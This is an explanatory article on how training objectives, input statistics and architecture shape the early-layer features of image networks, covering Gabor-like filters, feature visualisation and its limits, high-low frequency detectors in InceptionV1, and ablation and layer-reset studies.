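# How the training objective shapes the features learned in early layers of neural networks

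## What early layers detect, and what it means to explain it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the results upward, until the last layer produces an answer, such as the probability that a photograph shows a leopard. The layers nearest the input are the early layers, and the rest are the later layers. In networks trained on photographs, the early layers nearly always learn to detect simple things, such as an edge at a particular angle or orange next to blue. They learn this even though the training procedure scores only the final answer and does not specify that any layer should detect edges.

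A common explanation for edge detectors in early layers is that later layers need them to build on, so training produces them. This explanation from later use combines at least three claims, and one can be true of a network while the others are false.

### How an image network computes and learns

Each neuron in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. This function is often rectification, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most of the evidence about early vision comes from convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input from only a small window of the image, and groups of neurons apply the same weights at different positions. Each shared set of weights is called a filter, or kernel. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013)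 describe layers that slide learned filters over the input, rectify the responses and, in some layers, keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which is called max pooling.

A filter with nine weights can detect an edge. Suppose it covers a window three pixels wide and three high, with weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and adds the results. If all nine pixels are equally bright, the products cancel and the response is 0. If the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the response is 3. If black and white are swapped, the sum is −3, which rectification turns into 0, so the network needs a second filter with the signs reversed to detect that edge too. Trained networks contain many such pairs. Filters can detect colour contrast in the same way, because each pixel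 has a red, a green and a blue value, and a filter with positive weights on one colour and negative weights on another responds to the contrast between them.

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction in a layer's activity (a weighted combination of neurons) responds to. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because a second-layer neuron takes input from a window of first-layer neurons, each of which has its own window on the image.

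Training starts from random weights. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier, this is usually a penalty that is zero when the network gives the correct label a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Backpropagation calculates, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty. It starts at the output and works down, computing an error signal at each layer that measures how the penalty would change if that layer's activity changed. It uses this signal to calculate a correction to the layer's weights and then, by the chain rule of calculus, the error signal for the layer below. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the procedure with the next batch of images.

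### What the first layers detect

The best-known picture of a first layer comes from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), in which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network now known as AlexNet to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet has eight layers of weights and about 60 million parameters. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Each filter therefore has 363 weights, and the layer has just under 35,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the network's parameters. These weights began as small random numbers. After roughly 90 passes through the images, the filters had become striped patches at various angles and spacings, along with blobs of colour. Given the network's pooling and step sizes, a neuron in the second layer has a receptive field of 51 by 51 pixels, large enough to contain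 a corner or a patch of texture.

The striped patches are oriented edge filters, and many come close to a Gabor function, a wave that fades out from its centre. For vertical stripes of width *w* and a patch of size *s*, the formula is exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · cos(2πx/w), and rotating the axes gives the other angles. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports a mean correlation of 92.61% between learned filters and their fitted Gabor functions. This somewhat overstates the layer's overall fit, because the average covers only the 48 best-fitting filters and the network had an extra filtering stage in front that kept blob-like filters out of the layer.

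Almost all networks trained on natural images learn such filters. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote that finding anything else "causes suspicion of poorly chosen hyperparameters or a software bug". They noted that edge filters and colour blobs appear under very different training objectives, including some that use no labels. One exception is an AlexNet described in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018). It was trained without labels on raw colour images, and most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the researchers ran the images through a Sobel filter, a hand-written edge finder much like the nine-weight example above, before giving them to the network.

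Comparing filters by eye is imprecise, so Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured their similarity. They split small image patches into components, ranging roughly from broad shading to fine detail, and computed a network's "energy profile", which is how strongly its filters respond to each component on average. When VGG11, a common architecture, was trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset from different random starts, the resulting profiles correlated at 0.99. The correlation with a different architecture, ResNet18, was 0.87. The correlation between a trained network and its own random starting point was −0.13, so the trained profile bore almost no resemblance to the initial one.

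Above the first layer, features become more complex, progressing from textures, short lines and corners to curves and the boundaries of objects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Together, these neurons cover all orientations. Other neurons, called high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine texture on one side and smooth shading on the other, and seem to help locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Language models also have early features, such as detectors for the previous word.

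It is odd that training keeps arriving at the same few kinds of first-layer filter. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, describes AlexNet's first-layer filters as "found purely by minimizing classification loss". That loss depends on the thousand probabilities the network outputs and contains no term for edges, and the first layer's 35,000 weights could be set in a great many ways.

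### Four candidate causes

One candidate is the input. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, and where the similarity breaks off there is often a contour. Chowers and Weiss found that colour values ten pixels apart still correlate at more than 0.5. An orderly first layer might simply reflect an orderly input. They worked this out exactly for a very simple network, with a single layer of filters, no rectification, and an output that averages the filters' responses over the image. If the labels are uncorrelated with each component of the patches taken singly, then after *t* steps of training the filters' sensitivity to component *i* is proportional to

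|1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

where λᵢ is the strength of that component in the training images and η is the size of each training step. Early on, this is roughly proportional to λᵢ, so the filters follow the strongest and coarsest variation in the images. After unlimited training it tends to 1/λᵢ, which cancels the differences between components, an operation known as whitening. Real training stops somewhere between the two. The labels have no effect on the shape of this curve, and there are no later layers with weights to learn.

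The formula matches the energy profiles of real, many-layered networks with correlations of 0.90 on ImageNet and 0.94 on CIFAR-10, although Chowers and Weiss chose *t* to give the best fit. It explains how coarse or fine the detail is that the layer responds to, but not why single filters settle on an edge at one angle. This is because an energy profile stays the same if one replaces the filters with suitably scrambled sums of one another, even though that would ruin every individual edge detector.

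The second candidate is the needs of the later layers, which the explanation from later use relies on. A curve detector is easier to build from short edges than from raw pixels. If sharper edge filters would let the later layers classify better, the error signal will push the first layer towards them.

Architecture also shapes early features, since small windows and shared weights already favour local patterns that can occur anywhere in an image. AlexNet was too big for one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two, with half the first-layer filters on each, and wired each half of the second layer only to the first-layer filters on its own processor. In every run, whatever the random start, one processor ended up with filters largely indifferent to colour and the other with filters largely specific to it. Both halves of the first layer received the same images,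 and the wiring that separated them was in the layers above, so it could affect the first-layer weights only through the error signal. This makes the effect of architecture hard to separate from the influence of later layers here. The split explains how the filters were sorted, but not why both kinds formed, because networks without it learn both kinds too.

The last candidate is the course of training. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, a set of lecture notes by Theodosis, presents evidence that gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure described above) picks up simple predictive features first, and that the layers nearest the input mostly reach their final state before those above. The notes also offer an intuition for why filters specialise. A sum of two edge detectors at different angles is hardly an edge detector, so a neuron that starts as a random mixture does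 better by becoming one or the other. If edge detectors form early in training, the later layers are still close to random at that point, and it is not obvious what those layers could need.

These causes necessarily act together in ordinary training. Backpropagation adjusts a first-layer filter by a sum of image patches, each weighted by the error signal at that location. The adjustment therefore depends on the statistics of the input and, through the error signal, on the later layers and the training objective.

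### Three readings of "because later layers need it"

Someone who says that an edge filter exists because later layers need it may mean that later layers use it now (*present use*). This claim is about the finished network, so one can test it there by following the weights from the filter to later layers, or by ablation, which means removing or overwriting the filter and measuring what changes. One argument that Olah and colleagues give for their curve detectors is of this kind. The neurons that use these detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect. Such evidence can be very good, but it doesn't show how the detector formed.

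They may instead mean that the error signal from later layers produced the filter during training. This claim, *production*, is about the filter's history. It is almost automatically true when all layers train together on one objective at the output, because the first-layer weights are then changed only by the error signal and minor influences such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights slightly. The claim worth testing is that the signal's content mattered, so that a signal carrying different information, or very little, would have produced a different filter. Testing this requires records of the weights during training, or experiments that change the signal while keeping the images and architecture fixed.

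Or they may mean that the filter would not have arisen without the later layers. Inspecting a finished network can't settle this claim, which we can call *dependence*, because it is about a network that nobody has trained yet. Testing it requires removing the later layers, or cutting their error signal, and training the early layer some other way. If edge filters still appear, filters of that kind don't depend on the later layers. If they don't appear, the result is inconclusive, because the substitute training method may just have been poor.

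Present use can be true of an edge filter even when production and dependence are false. In *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Sarwar, Panda and Roy set the first layer's filters to fixed Gabor functions at equally spaced angles, such as 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and trained only the later layers. If silencing the vertical-edge filter makes the trained network misclassify more digits, then later layers use that filter, and present use is true. Production is false because the filter came from a formula and no error signal changed it. Dependence is false because the filter was complete before the later layers had learned anything, and it would have been the same with no layers above it.

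Heavy reliance on hand-designed filters is also plausible. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) reports a network whose early layers are all fixed, designed filters, followed by a deep learned network that receives only their output. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 11.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet.

Ablation and weight-tracing could give the same results on a learned filter as on one with the same weights that an engineer typed in, so these methods cannot distinguish the two. Nobody explains a typed-in filter by how later layers use it, but the reason for treating learned filters differently has to come from other evidence.

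Learned filters can also be useful to later layers that played no part in training them. Yosinski and colleagues trained a network on half of ImageNet's categories, froze its first layer, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained those on the other half. The new network did almost as well as one trained from scratch on the second half. But the original network's later layers had helped shape the frozen filters, so the experiment doesn't settle whether first-layer filters depend on the later layers they are trained with.

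A training objective can also produce a feature that other objectives would have produced too. *Unsupervised learning of features and object boundaries from local prediction* (2022) describes networks that learned from unlabelled images through prediction between neighbouring locations, and all of them developed Gabor-like striped filters. Sparse coding, which tries to describe each image patch with few active elements, produces similar filters without a classifier. The error signal from later layers may therefore have set all 363 weights of an edge filter in AlexNet, even if training with a different objective would have produced a similar filter.

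## What feature visualisation and weights show about the use of early features

Present use is the easiest of the three claims to check. Researchers have done the most thorough work of this kind on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors described above. They first work out what the neurons in neighbouring layers detect, because a large weight between two neurons means little unless you know what both respond to. They then read the weights between those layers to see which neurons feed which.

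### Making and checking a feature visualisation

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to synthesise an image that activates it strongly, known as a feature visualisation. This applies the machinery of training to the image instead of the network. The weights stay fixed, backpropagation calculates how each pixel affects the chosen neuron's activation, and every pixel moves slightly in the direction that raises it. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), each step is essentially

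x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation and η is the step size. The image usually starts as random noise and goes through several hundred steps. The process stops at a local peak, an image that no small change would improve, so different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

Without further constraints, the image tends to fill with fine-grained artefacts. *SALVE* (2025), a paper on editing the internal features of networks, describes the usual remedies. The objective penalises large pixel values and total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The procedure also transforms the image at random before each step, for instance by shifting or rotating it slightly, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes build up. The final image therefore depends on these choices as well as on the neuron.

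Visualisations give better evidence than photographs do about what makes a neuron fire. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from 2020, Olah describes a neuron in a middle layer that fires for photographs of dogs' heads. The photographs don't show whether it detects whole heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads, because real dogs have all of these together. The visualisation shows snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which suggests that the neuron responds to the combination. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, argue more generally that every pixel that differs from the starting noise changed because the change made the neuron fire more strongly. This is a slight overstatement, since the smoothing penalties also change pixels.

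Researchers usually check a visualisation against dataset examples, synthetic tuning curves and weights. Dataset examples are photographs, typically from the training set, that activate the neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled them from ten bands between zero and the maximum activation, because the top examples alone can make a neuron look more selective than it is. A synthetic tuning curve, a method from neuroscience, plots the neuron's response to artificial images in which one property, such as the angle of an edge, changes in steps. Researchers use the weights from the layer below to check whether the network could compute the feature that the images suggest.

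### How far to trust the images

These checks matter because a visualisation can misrepresent what a neuron detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations had nothing to do with their ordinary behaviour. They started with two units in InceptionV1's last layer, one for feathers and one for donuts, and trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the images generated during visualisation. They then added a unit that receives the feather signal when the classifier identifies a photograph and the donut signal otherwise. On photographs the new unit detects feathers, but its visualisation shows a donut. When they did this for every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

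A second method needed no classifier. In ResNet-50, another image network, Geirhos and colleagues gave each unit in a middle layer an extra component that stays at zero for natural images and switches on only at much higher activations. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change. The method also worked in an earlier layer. It works because visualisations usually drive units in ordinary networks much harder than photographs do. A visualisation therefore shows how a unit behaves at activation levels it rarely or never reaches in use.

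Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, since that is the version researchers study. For ten classes, they compared the activity produced in each layer by visualisations of last-layer units with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored about 0, which means that a cat visualisation produced activity no more like that of a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph did. An ordinary change of dataset does not explain this result, because photographs from two other datasets, one with no ImageNet categories, still resembled one another more than the visualisations resembled photographs in all but the last few layers.

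This is weaker evidence against visualisations of early neurons than it may seem. The test covered only last-layer units, which Geirhos and colleagues chose because the correct answer for each is known. An image can excite the cat unit by an unusual route through the early layers, but this tells us little about whether the visualisation of an early curve detector is accurate. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they object to the mismatch in the middle and higher layers.

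Geirhos and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which does apply to early neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation depends on a single number between 0 and 1, with its minimum at 0 and its maximum at 1. One neuron might stay at its minimum until 0.5 and then climb, while another with the same extremes might reach its maximum by 0.5 and stay there. They prove that someone who knows only the extremes cannot, in general, do better than guess the value halfway between them everywhere, even if they also know that the function is a neural network or that it never decreases. This is a worst-case result, and the paper leaves open how often trained neurons behave this way.

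Visualisations also help people only modestly in predicting how a unit behaves. In an earlier experiment that Geirhos and colleagues cite, people predicted correctly 68% of the time with visualisations and 60% of the time with no images. Simple alternatives, such as photographs that strongly activate the unit, did about as well, at 66% to 67%.

Later researchers have mostly responded by changing the method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) modifies a photograph to bring out a feature already in it. In much the same test as Geirhos and colleagues used, conventional visualisations again did badly, while the accentuated images correlated with natural photographs even more closely than the photographs did with one another. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead uses statistics from real images to guide the synthesis, to reduce artefacts and repetitive patterns. Neither result makes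 the older pictures of InceptionV1 more reliable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, so a claim about an early neuron deserves more trust when it also rests on tuning curves and weights.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" (2020) surveys all 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers and sorts most of them into families. A family might contain a dozen neurons that detect the same feature at different angles or in different colours.

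| Layer | Typical features |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | edges at one angle, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | edges regardless of exact position or which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | lines (about a quarter of the neurons), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour, changes from fine to coarse texture |
| mixed3b | boundaries of objects, spirals and other curved shapes, parting fur, crude heads |

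The weights show how each layer builds its features from those below it. In the second layer, some neurons have positive weights from two edge filters with opposite signs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. In the third layer, small curve detectors have positive weights from detectors of short edges that lie end to end at gradually changing angles.

Olah estimated in his talk that his team understood about 80% of early vision and roughly 3,000 of the network's 10,000 or so neurons overall. How much the survey covers therefore depends on what counts as understanding a neuron. Some early neurons were the subject of whole articles, while others were inspected for only a few minutes. The team also described its families of neurons as ad hoc groupings, some of which might not reflect real divisions in the network.

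The survey also explicitly explains early features by their later use, stating that gradient descent creates a feature only if later features can use it. The team suggested asking which later features gave rise to each early one. For example, they thought that the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a form because the boundary detectors in the next layer use them.

### High-low frequency detectors

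Schubert and colleagues found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that detect fine texture beside smooth shading. Visualisations of these neurons all show the contrast, and it persisted when the researchers generated several visualisations of one neuron at once and optimised them to differ. The photographs that activate the neurons often show something sharp against a blurred background, such as a microphone's grille or a hummingbird's head. Others show brushed metal beside a shiny screen on the same MP3 player, or the text of a watermark. The neurons therefore respond to a change in texture, whether or not it marks the edge of an object.

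To measure the tuning curves, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the division and the ratio between the two patterns. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the detectors covered the full circle. Because the researchers built these images themselves, this evidence does not share the weaknesses of feature visualisation.

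The weights suggest that each detector combines neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in any arrangement, and gets its angle from where it places them, rather than combining neurons that already respond to texture changes at a particular angle. In each detector, most of the strong weights from the layer below come from two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The same two groups recur in all the detectors, and only the spatial layout of the weights differs.

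To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues factorised the weights, which means approximating a large table of numbers by a few simpler ones multiplied together. If *W*(*d*, *p*, *c*) is the weight to detector *d* from input neuron *c* at position *p*, the approximation is

W(d, p, c) ≈ S₁(d, p) · H(c) + S₂(d, p) · L(c)

The lists *H* and *L* contain no negative numbers and give each input neuron's contribution to each part. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are maps of position whose values can be positive or negative. The factorisation used only the weights, with no information about texture, but when the researchers showed the network artificial patterns, the combination of neurons in *H* responded to fine patterns and the combination in *L* to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle. The two maps were nearly mirror images, so fine texture excites a detector on one side, where coarse texture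 inhibits it, and the reverse holds on the other side.

This may look cleaner in InceptionV1 than it is, because the connection between these two layers passes through a narrow intermediate stage. The weights are therefore already a product of two smaller tables, much like the factorisation. Schubert and colleagues point this out, and report finding similar parts in other networks that lack this stage.

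Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall strength of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries of some kind. Across the layer as a whole, the detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, lines, curves and patterns. One boundary neuron, number 345, is excited by high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line, and also by edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Through negative weights, a detector that signals a change of texture can also inhibit a neuron in a place where the object should continue unbroken.

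The boundary neurons respond in about the same way whichever side has the fine detail. Neuron 345 has strong positive weights from detectors for fine texture on the left and from detectors for fine texture on the right. This makes sense for finding an object's outline, since either the object or the background can be the blurred one.

This is good evidence that the trained network uses these early features. The weights match the connections the hypothesis predicts, and the texture groups passed a test that didn't rely on visualisation. It doesn't show how much worse the boundary neurons would perform without these inputs, because the size of a weight doesn't show how often the detector fires or whether edges and colour would be enough on their own. Measuring the effect of removing these inputs requires ablation.

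### The same features in other networks

Schubert and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The detectors appeared at a relative depth (layer number divided by total number of layers) of 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% in InceptionV4, compared with about 33% in InceptionV1. In each network, they were single neurons that together covered the full circle of angles. An AlexNet trained on photographs of places, a substantially different dataset, also contained three candidate detectors.

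Four networks of different designs are unlikely to have learned the same unusual feature by accident. But all four were trained to classify photographs, so they share most of the candidate causes. The feature could recur because the training images were similar, because later layers need similar inputs, or because the networks stack small filters in a similar way. In the same period, Olah listed how widely features recur across models as an open question.

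Mouse visual cortex offers a comparison from outside this family of networks. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons while mice looked at photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. They used the network to synthesise twenty images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible, each with at least 85% of the neuron's strongest predicted response. When the mice saw these images, the neurons averaged 75% of their response to the single best image. Testing the images on real neurons is a more direct check than most visualisations get, although the stimuli were again unusual. Only 0.006% of 41 million crops from natural photographs were predicted to excite a neuron as strongly as the synthesised images.

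Many of the neurons had receptive fields in two parts. One part responded to a texture even when it shifted, and the other responded to a fixed pattern. In about three-quarters of neurons, the shifting texture had the finer detail. Ding and colleagues compare these neurons to high-low frequency detectors. They also used the predictive network to test artificial pictures in which gratings filled an object and its background. The network predicted that 99.1% of 1,200 neurons would respond most strongly to a picture with a boundary, and that for 39.2% the boundary would be a difference in fineness alone. A mouse's brain doesn't learn from ImageNet labels, so something close to this feature can arise without a classifier's training objective. But mice presumably need to find the edges of objects too, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the feature arises because later stages of processing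 use it.

### Neurons that hide features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, though the account so far has treated each neuron as having one role. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a combination of neurons. Inspecting one neuron at a time does not reveal such features.

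Gorton looked for them in the same five layers with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity *x* as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each *dᵢ* is a direction, *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly it is present and *b* is a constant. There are two to eight times as many directions as neurons, depending on the layer, but a penalty keeps most of the *fᵢ* at zero for any given image. The aim is for each direction to correspond to one feature.

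Gorton found curve detectors in mixed3b that nobody had seen in the neurons. Olah and colleagues had described the curve neurons as covering all orientations, but Gorton tested them with artificial curves and found several orientations that no neuron responded to. Some of the autoencoder's directions did respond to these orientations. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responded to curves at two very different angles into two ordinary curve detectors and a double detector that still responded to both angles. With a stronger penalty, the double detector shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the double detector was an artefact of the method. The features found therefore depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

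This affects explanations of early features that rely on how later layers use them. Someone who finds no neuron for a certain curve may conclude that later layers don't use that curve, even though the network represents it across several neurons. A later neuron may also represent more than one feature. Neuron 376 in mixed3b is one of the four object boundary detectors that Schubert and colleagues chose as examples of what high-low frequency detectors feed. Gorton's autoencoder splits it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. "Eight of the top twenty" is therefore a count of neurons, and a count of features might differ.

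Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples without systematically measuring how common they are. The autoencoders for the two deepest layers each covered only one branch, a group of neurons that share a filter size. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers, which would make it even harder to interpret the network one layer at a time.

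### From use to origin

High-low frequency detectors may have formed because they help detect boundaries, or they may have formed for some other reason and boundary neurons then came to use them. The wiring around the detectors fits both explanations equally well. Training adjusts mixed3b's weights to make the best use of whatever mixed3a provides, so boundary neurons would probably acquire strong weights from useful texture detectors even if an engineer had set those detectors by hand, as with the fixed Gabor filters described earlier.

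The final weights contain a little evidence about how a detector formed. The error signal at a detector is the sum of the error signals at the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If a detector has strong weights to boundary neurons, those neurons were therefore influencing it by the end of training. They may not have influenced it while it was forming, because the weights may have been small and random then.

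The explanation also came after the fact, which counts against it. Schubert and colleagues write that curve detectors are easy to anticipate, because one can guess how edges would form them and how the network would use them, but that they would not have expected high-low frequency detectors. They could describe the use clearly once they had found the neurons. But they already knew that a classifier might benefit from finding the boundaries of objects, and this hadn't led them to predict the feature. When they consider where the detectors might be absent, they imagine an artificial dataset, which would change the images but not necessarily what later layers need.

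The boundary neurons respond whichever side has the fine texture, while each detector responds to only one arrangement. This is partly because a single weighted sum of fine and coarse texture on the left and right can't pick out both arrangements. The totals for "fine, coarse" and "coarse, fine" add up to the same number as the totals for "fine, fine" and "coarse, coarse", because each pair uses the same four weights. The two mixed arrangements therefore can't both score higher than both uniform ones. To detect either kind of boundary, a network needs an intermediate step, which a pair of opposite detectors provides.

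But a high-low frequency detector isn't the only intermediate feature that would work. One neuron could measure the total amount of fine texture on both sides, and another could fire only when fine texture fills both. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives a positive result when only one side has fine texture, and zero when both or neither do. The need to detect boundaries therefore explains why networks would learn some intermediate feature, but not why several different networks learned this one.

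## What happens when early features are removed or replaced

Ablation can measure how much a network's answers depend on an early feature, which the weights alone can't show. The result depends partly on what replaces the removed part, so different ablation methods can give different results for the same neuron.

### Methods of ablation

The simplest method sets a neuron's activation to zero for every input. In a convolutional network, this usually means silencing one filter at every position in the image. Zero can be an unusual value for a neuron that is normally active, so some researchers use the neuron's average activation over many images instead. This removes the variation between images but keeps the activation at its usual level. A third option, resample ablation, copies in the neuron's activation from another, randomly chosen input. This value is realistic but gives later layers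 no information about the current input.

Researchers can also reset a layer to the random weights it had before training, while all other layers keep their trained weights. This measures how much the rest of the trained network relies on what training changed in that layer.

Researchers can test an explanation of a learned part of a network by hand-building a replacement based on it. If the replacement behaves the same way, the explanation has probably captured what matters. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes a related automatic method that replaces units with constants or with weighted sums of the remaining units. If a weighted sum works as well as the original unit, the remaining units already carried that unit's information.

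### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement for ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, whose behaviour they had described in *Curve Detectors*. Each neuron prefers curves at one orientation, responds less as the curve turns away from it, and tolerates a wide range of radii and colours. Neuron 379, which they studied most closely, fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. A simple drawing of the right curve can raise a curve detector's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

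The researchers worked out the algorithm by tracing the weights back towards the input. Gabor-like filters feed neurons that detect rough, short lines. These feed detectors for cleaner lines and small curves, which feed the full curve detectors. At each step, the weights follow the pattern already described for small curve detectors, with shorter segments arranged along the shape the neuron detects. The same arrangement repeats, rotated, for each orientation, so roughly 50,000 weights can be described in a few sentences.

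They then set the weights of a new network by hand, following this description instead of copying InceptionV1's weights. When they showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-set neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did. The hand-set neurons handled varied colours and textures less well.

The resemblance between the artificial and natural neurons is strong evidence that short edges are enough to build a curve detector, and that InceptionV1 builds its own this way. But the comparison covers only the activations of ten neurons. To find out how much the network's classifications depend on these neurons, one would need to replace the natural neurons with the artificial ones and measure the accuracy. The artificial neurons also weren't trained, so the resemblance can't show how the natural ones formed.

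### Keeping only what a feature needs

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time, and the researcher has to decide which weights to ignore. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, automated the choice. They picked a neuron in a middle or late layer and scored every kernel below it, where a kernel is the small grid of weights connecting one filter to one filter in the next layer. One of their scores averages, over the weights *w* in a kernel,

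|w · ∂f/∂w|

where *f* is the chosen neuron's activation. Setting *w* to zero changes *f* by about −*w* · ∂*f*/∂*w*, so the score estimates how much the neuron would miss that weight. They kept the kernels with the highest scores, set the rest to zero and did no retraining.

The researchers tested 60 randomly chosen filters in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, and kept between 0.1% and 99% of the kernels. For each pruned circuit, they correlated the filter's activations on 2,000 photographs with its original activations. Pruning with scores of this kind preserved features better than keeping the largest weights. Some features survived extreme pruning, while others degraded much sooner.

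A circuit found in this way contains early filters that are sufficient for a later feature, but other early filters might also have been sufficient. The circuit may also behave differently from the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, applies pruning to category output units and measures how well each circuit performs its unit's original task. The median circuit needed 5.0% of its connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. The median score peaked at 188% of the unpruned score, with 13.3% of the connections left. The abstract suggests that inhibition settles competition between pathways in the full network, and that pruning removes some of the interference.

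### Silencing one neuron at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the ones a network most needs. They studied a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, or each whole filter in the convolutional networks, they calculated a class selectivity index,

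(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that fires for only one class scores 1, and one that fires equally for all classes scores 0. They then set each neuron to zero and measured the increase in test loss.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In all three kinds of network, ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones.

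This fits the idea that early features serve many classes at once. An edge filter would probably score close to 0, since photographs of every class contain edges. But Morcos and colleagues measured only class selectivity, and say their results may not extend to feature selectivity. Layer size may also explain some of the greater damage in early layers. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 filters in its first layer and 512 in its last, so silencing one filter removes a much larger share of the first layer than of the last.

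Whether early layers handle simple features depends on the kind of network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes the effects of removing groups of filters from a DCGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, here of a face. Removing one group turned brown hair blond. The network's first layer contributes to high-level facial features, and its later layers add edges, textures and colours. This order suggests that classifiers have edge detectors in their early layers because those layers are next to the pixels, whereas in a generator the last layers are.

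### Resetting whole layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one layer at a time in trained networks, without retraining. They either restored the layer's initial weights or drew new random weights from the same distribution. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, restoring the first layer's initial weights severely damaged the network's performance. Restoring any single later layer had little effect. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not explain the difference.

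In VGG networks, a family of plain convolutional networks, the layers near the input were again sensitive and those near the output robust. In ResNets, sensitive layers were spread throughout the network. Most blocks in a ResNet add their output to a copy of their input, so information can get past a damaged block. Resetting one such block raised the ImageNet error rate, on average, from 31.74% to 32.42% in the 152-layer ResNet and from 34.74% to 38.54% in the 50-layer version. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) also found that larger speech recognition models have more layers that tolerate a reset.

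At least in the MNIST and VGG networks, then, the rest of the network relies heavily on what the first layer learned. However, networks that tolerated having individual layers reset generally did not tolerate having those layers reset together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the layers above the first in a five-hidden-layer MNIST network, the network failed, although each of those layers had seemed dispensable when reset alone.

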